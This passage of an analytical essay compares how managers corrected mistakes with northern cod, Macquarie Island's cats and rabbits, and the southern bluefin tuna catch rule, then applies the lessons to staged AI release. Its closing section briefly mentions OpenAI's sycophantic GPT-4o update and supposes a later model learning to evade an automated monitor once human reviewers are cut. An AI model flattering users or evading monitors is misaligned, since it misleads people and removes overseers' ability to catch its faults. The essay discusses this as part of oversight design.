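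The measurements also disagree. Boats have been catching more cod, but fishermen have not returned more of the tags that scientists attach to some of the fish. If the tag returns are accurate, fishing kills a smaller share of the stock than the catches and surveys suggest. Scientists had been having to revise their earlier estimates each year as new data came in, so they left out all tagging data from 2020 onwards. This made the estimates stable, but it didn't make the remaining data more accurate, and nobody has yet explained why tag returns haven't risen with catches. The research survey also had no usable results for 2021 or 2022, and its 2025 coverage was incomplete.

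In June 2026 the fisheries minister raised the commercial quota to 59,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) attributes the increase to science-based management and conversations with fishermen and Indigenous communities. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, is concerned about the stock's long-term future, partly because the government had also opened the recreational fishery seven days a week. Nobody measures the recreational catch directly, and scientists no longer estimate it for the years since 2020 because their estimates relied on the tags.

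The risk looks smaller than in the 1980s. Fishing killed only about 4 per cent of cod aged five and over in 2025, and even if the real stock were half the estimate, the figure would be about 8 per cent. With total catches of 64,301 tonnes a year, the scientists projected a 44 per cent chance that the spawning stock would shrink by 2029 and a 5 per cent chance that it would be back in the critical zone. These projections assume that capelin, which the scientists say are hard to predict, stay at recent levels. But the government now sets the quota for one year at a time, so it at least has a chance to change course each year.

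### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island lies about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. Sealers and other visitors brought cats there in the early nineteenth century, and rabbits about 60 years later. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*, the rabbit population peaked at 130,000 in 1978, when managers released the myxoma virus, which is deadly to rabbits. Rabbit numbers eventually dropped to about 20,000 and the vegetation recovered. The cats, with fewer rabbits to eat, turned to seabirds. Managers then set out to remove the cats and killed the last one in 2000. Rabbits multiplied again and stripped large areas of the island.

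In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) blamed the removal of the cats for the damage to the island. The case became a standard example of an intervention that backfires, because the managers' simple model, in which fewer cats meant more seabirds, left out the rabbits.

Dowding, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, disputed nearly every part of this story. They pointed out that rabbits had first established themselves on an island full of cats, and had been at least as numerous in the 1970s, before effective cat control began. They thought a bigger change was the failing supply of the virus. No new stock was available from early 1999 to late 2000, the last batch had an expiry date of April 2002, and the remaining vials ran out in 2006. Two decades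 of regrowth had also left plenty for rabbits to eat. Bergstrom and colleagues had left out breeding when they calculated that the cats could have eaten nearly all the rabbits on the island. At the rate measured in the 1970s, 2,000 females would produce almost 40,000 young a year.

In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom and colleagues answered with new data on how many rabbits the rangers had infected each year by shooting them with pellets soaked in the virus. They still found that removing the cats had added about 20,000 to 40,000 rabbits, and that the virus had either a small effect or no clear effect. They also explained how rabbits could have spread in the nineteenth century despite the cats, which then had far more seabirds to eat.

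Their figures for the virus are less decisive than they suggest. In the model where the virus mattered, removing the cats added 0.165 to the logarithm (base 10) of rabbit numbers, multiplying the numbers by about 1.5. Each infected rabbit subtracted 0.00034 from the logarithm. If rangers had been infecting 500 rabbits a year and then stopped, the model would add 500 × 0.00034 = 0.17, about as much as removing the cats. Because the cats and the virus disappeared at nearly the same time, no analysis of these data can separate their effects cleanly, and Dowding and colleagues' mixture of causes seems more likely than either cause alone.

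They also disagree about how far the outcome was a surprise. The 1996 plan for removing the cats noted that rabbits might increase and budgeted for the virus, but its writers did not know that production of the virus would stop. Bergstrom and colleagues reply that the plan mentioned the danger in a single sentence, and that managers who had expected an increase on this scale would have arranged other controls as soon as they heard the news about production. Both accounts may be right. The managers had foreseen the increase but underestimated it, and they depended on a virus supply that somebody else could stop.

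### Undoing the damage

The rabbit population peaked in 2006, and in 2007 the Australian and Tasmanian governments committed A$24.7 million to remove the rabbits, along with the island's rats and mice. *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) reports that in 2010 helicopter crews spread poisoned bait over only 8 per cent of the island before bad weather forced them to give up. Searchers found 960 dead animals, many of them seabirds and other species the bait was not meant for.

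After the failed attempt, the managers released a second virus before trying again in 2011. It killed an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the rabbits, which left fewer poisoned carcasses for seabirds to scavenge. This time the crews baited the whole island at least twice. Searchers found 1,464 carcasses, or 0.11 per hectare, compared with 0.93 the year before. Hunters with dogs then killed the 13 rabbits they could find, including a litter of four young. Teams searched for two more years without seeing another, and the managers declared success in 2014.

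The Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island's astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits* describes tussock grass twice the height of a person on slopes that rabbits had stripped bare. Populations of scavenging seabirds, which the bait had reduced, are returning to their former size. Some of the damage could not be reversed. The rabbits worsened erosion that contributed to landslides, one of which killed hundreds of king penguins. But removing the cats also had benefits. They had been killing about 60,000 seabirds a year, and in 2000 grey petrels bred on the island for the first time in more than 80 years.

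Correction took more than a decade, longer than cod managers had between the first serious warnings and the collapse. It worked because anyone could see the rabbits and the bare hillsides, most of the plants could grow back, and two governments could pay for a remedy that didn't depend on knowing exactly why the rabbits had multiplied. It also required a way to clear rabbits and rodents from an island that large, and Dowding and colleagues point out that nobody had one when managers decided to remove the cats.

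### A catch rule tested on simulated tuna

Southern bluefin tuna had also declined under management. Governments gradually lowered the catch quota during the 1980s without halting the decline, according to TRAFFIC's *A review of the southern bluefin tuna fishery*. By 2009 the spawning stock was at or below about 5 per cent of its unfished level. The CCSBT, the international commission responsible for the species, says its decision-making had broken down. Its members had conflicting views about the state of the stock and no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a catch limit.

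In 2011 the commission adopted a fixed rule for calculating the limit, and in 2019 it replaced this with the one it uses now, called the Cape Town Procedure. The full stock assessment plays no part in the calculation. The rule needs only three sets of measurements, which it combines as follows:

new limit = old limit × (1 + c + k) × g.

The number g depends on how many two-year-old tuna there are. To estimate this, scientists take a small tissue sample from thousands of these fish, release them, and a year later compare their DNA with samples from the catch. In 2016 they sampled 2,952 fish, then 15,389 from the catch, and found 20 matches. If the released fish had mixed evenly with the rest, there were about 2,952 × 15,389/20 = 2.27 million. Unlike a catch rate, this estimate doesn't depend on skippers' skill at finding fish. But with only 20 matches, its typical error was about 22 per cent.

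If the recent average is between 1 million and 2.6 million young fish, g is 1 and has no effect. Below that range, g is the average divided by 1 million, raised to the power 1.5. An average of 800,000 gives 0.8^1.5 = 0.72, which cuts the limit by 28 per cent. Above the range, g is the average divided by 2.6 million, raised to the power 0.25, so an average of 3.2 million would raise the limit by 5 per cent. The rule therefore lowers the limit much more sharply when young fish are scarce than it raises it when they are plentiful.

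The number k depends on whether the adult population is growing. Scientists judge this from the DNA of young fish and adults, counting how often they find a parent and its offspring or two half-siblings. The fewer adults there are, the more often such pairs turn up. The number c depends on the commercial catch rate, and is zero unless its average over the last four years falls outside a wide band.

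Suppose the limit is 20,647 tonnes, the catch rate is within its band, and adults are increasing by 3 per cent a year, which makes k about 0.036. With 800,000 young fish, the formula gives 20,647 × 1.036 × 0.716, or about 15,300 tonnes. But the commission caps each change at 3,000 tonnes, so the limit would fall only to 17,647 tonnes. The cap gives fleets time to adjust but slows the response when the stock is in trouble.

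Before adopting the rule, the commission's scientists tested it on many simulated fisheries. They built a set of detailed population models to cover the plausible range of conditions, including illegal and unreported catches. They ran a wide variety of candidate rules on these models and adjusted the rule to the commission's aim of a 50 per cent chance that the tuna's breeding capacity would exceed 30 per cent of its unfished level by 2035. The simple rule had to work acceptably across the detailed models, so no one had to decide which of them was right. The control engineers similarly design for every system within an error limit, but simulations can only sample the possibilities and don't prove anything about the ones in between.

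The real fishery might also behave unlike any of the simulated ones. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* requires scientists to check every year whether new data fall outside the range on which they tested the rule. If so, they consider how serious the discrepancy is and may advise the commission to override the calculated limit. Nobody can list all such circumstances in advance, according to the document, which forbids using them as an excuse for "tinkering".

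So far the results are good. In 2026, the CCSBT's scientific committee estimated breeding capacity at 28 per cent of the unfished level, up from 23 per cent in 2023. The commission now expects to reach its target by 2028, seven years early. It has raised the catch limit from 17,647 tonnes a year in 2021–2023 to 23,647 for 2027–2029, about twice the 2009 limit.

We can't be sure the rule caused the recovery, because we can't observe what would have happened if the commission had kept arguing. Members had already reduced catches in 2006, and several good breeding years could have helped under any system. The rule's clearest achievement is giving members an agreed way to set the limit, including when they have to lower it.

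A recent check found that the catch rate for 2025 was above the tested range. The committee called this an exceptional circumstance but judged the risk to be low and left the new limit unchanged. That seems reasonable, since the rule had calculated the limit before this figure was available, and the assessment shows the stock growing. But high catch rates can mislead managers when fish gather, as they did with the cod. The Australian fleet has also begun to catch mainly two-year-olds instead of three-year-olds. The tagging programme needs samples from three-year-olds, so its estimates could become less precise if those samples become harder to get.

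### How much time a correction has

Of the four things that decided these cases, delay is the easiest to calculate. Suppose some kind of damage doubles every T years, people first notice it at size s, and it becomes unacceptable at size L. They then have

T × log₂(L/s)

years to confirm the problem, agree on a remedy and make it work. If rabbits double every year, and rangers notice them at 30,000 and can tolerate 120,000, the rangers have two years. Earlier detection helps less than one might expect, because noticing the rabbits at 15,000 would add only one year. A slower doubling time helps much more.

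The tuna rule is slow by this standard. Scientists who tag two-year-olds in 2025 get an estimate in about 2027. The next regular calculation is due in 2028 and sets the limits from 2030, five years after the tagging. The commission can tolerate this delay because tuna live for decades and it now allows fishing at only about 55 per cent of the rate that would produce the largest sustainable catch. The same delay could be dangerous if the margin were smaller.

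An early measurement helps little if it has the same fault as the model it is meant to check. Trawler catch rates could be consistent with the quotas based on them while the cod disappeared. The tuna rule also uses a catch rate, but combines it with two measures that don't depend on how easily boats find fish.

How much a late correction can achieve depends on how reversible the harm is. When one university banned single-use water bottles, students who had forgotten their reusable ones bought more sugary drinks, according to *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, AI Safety Book's page of review questions for Dan Hendrycks's textbook. The university didn't need to foresee this, because it could lift the ban. By contrast, Canada could stop its cod fishery in a day, but doing so could not restore the fish.

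Finally, somebody must have the power to stop and be willing to use it. A Canadian minister could close the fishery at any time, but doing so meant putting thousands of people out of work based on disputed estimates. The tuna commission's members made part of such a decision early, by adopting a rule before they knew whose catches it would cut.

### Building AI in stages

Many engineers try to limit their mistakes by starting with small systems. The best-known version of this idea is in *Systemantics* (1975), the American paediatrician John Gall's half-humorous book about why systems fail. Gall claimed that every complex system that works grew from a simple system that worked, and that a complex system designed from scratch never works and can't be patched until it does. Steinhardt draws on this rule in arguing for caution with complex AI systems, and Bradon similarly advises growing electricity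 grids and other systems from small beginnings.

Gall's rule describes where working systems come from, so it is little help in predicting what happens to simple systems as they grow. Suppose the owners of 100 small systems that work expand them, and 30 still work afterwards. All 30 grew from small systems that worked, which fits the rule, but 70 per cent of the expansions failed. Gall's "never" is also too strong for systems that engineers can analyse well, such as the X-29's control loops.

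The AI Safety Book page is more cautious. It says that scaling up a small, safe system is more likely to succeed than building a large one from scratch, but doesn't guarantee safety, because new properties can "switch on" as systems grow. For example, Braess's link road would have succeeded in a trial with 2,000 drivers because its harmful effect appears only in heavier traffic.

What a developer increases from one stage to the next therefore matters. Suppose an AI model does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. If the developer releases it in stages of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million conversations, the harm will occur on average 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times. If reviewers recognise the problem after about ten cases, they can stop the release during the third stage, with roughly 11 cases instead of more than 100.

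This works when each conversation carries the same risk at every stage. It doesn't work for effects that appear only when very many people or AI agents use a system at once, just as a trial with few drivers doesn't reveal the problem with the link road. Safe results from a small model also don't show that a more capable model will be safe, because the more capable model may be able to do things the small one couldn't.

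OpenAI also released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in stages, but the small trial didn't reveal the fault. OpenAI limited the harm by quickly reversing the update, which it could do because it controlled every copy of the model. A developer that lets people download a model can't recall those copies.

Macquarie Island did tolerably well with cats, a virus and few rabbits, and it is doing very well with none of them, but it did worse in between. Gall's rule leaves out this difficulty. A developer could get into a similar position by cutting back human review because an automated monitor is catching the problems. If a later model then learns to evade the monitor, as the rabbits outlasted the supply of virus, no experienced reviewers will be left. To avoid this, the developer would have to test each intermediate arrangement as carefully as the final one, and keep the reviewers until it had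 done so.

AI developers could also borrow the tuna commission's yearly check. Before each stage, they would write down the range of results their tests covered, and hold back the next stage if any result fell outside that range. Surprisingly good results would count as outside the range too, as the high catch rate did.
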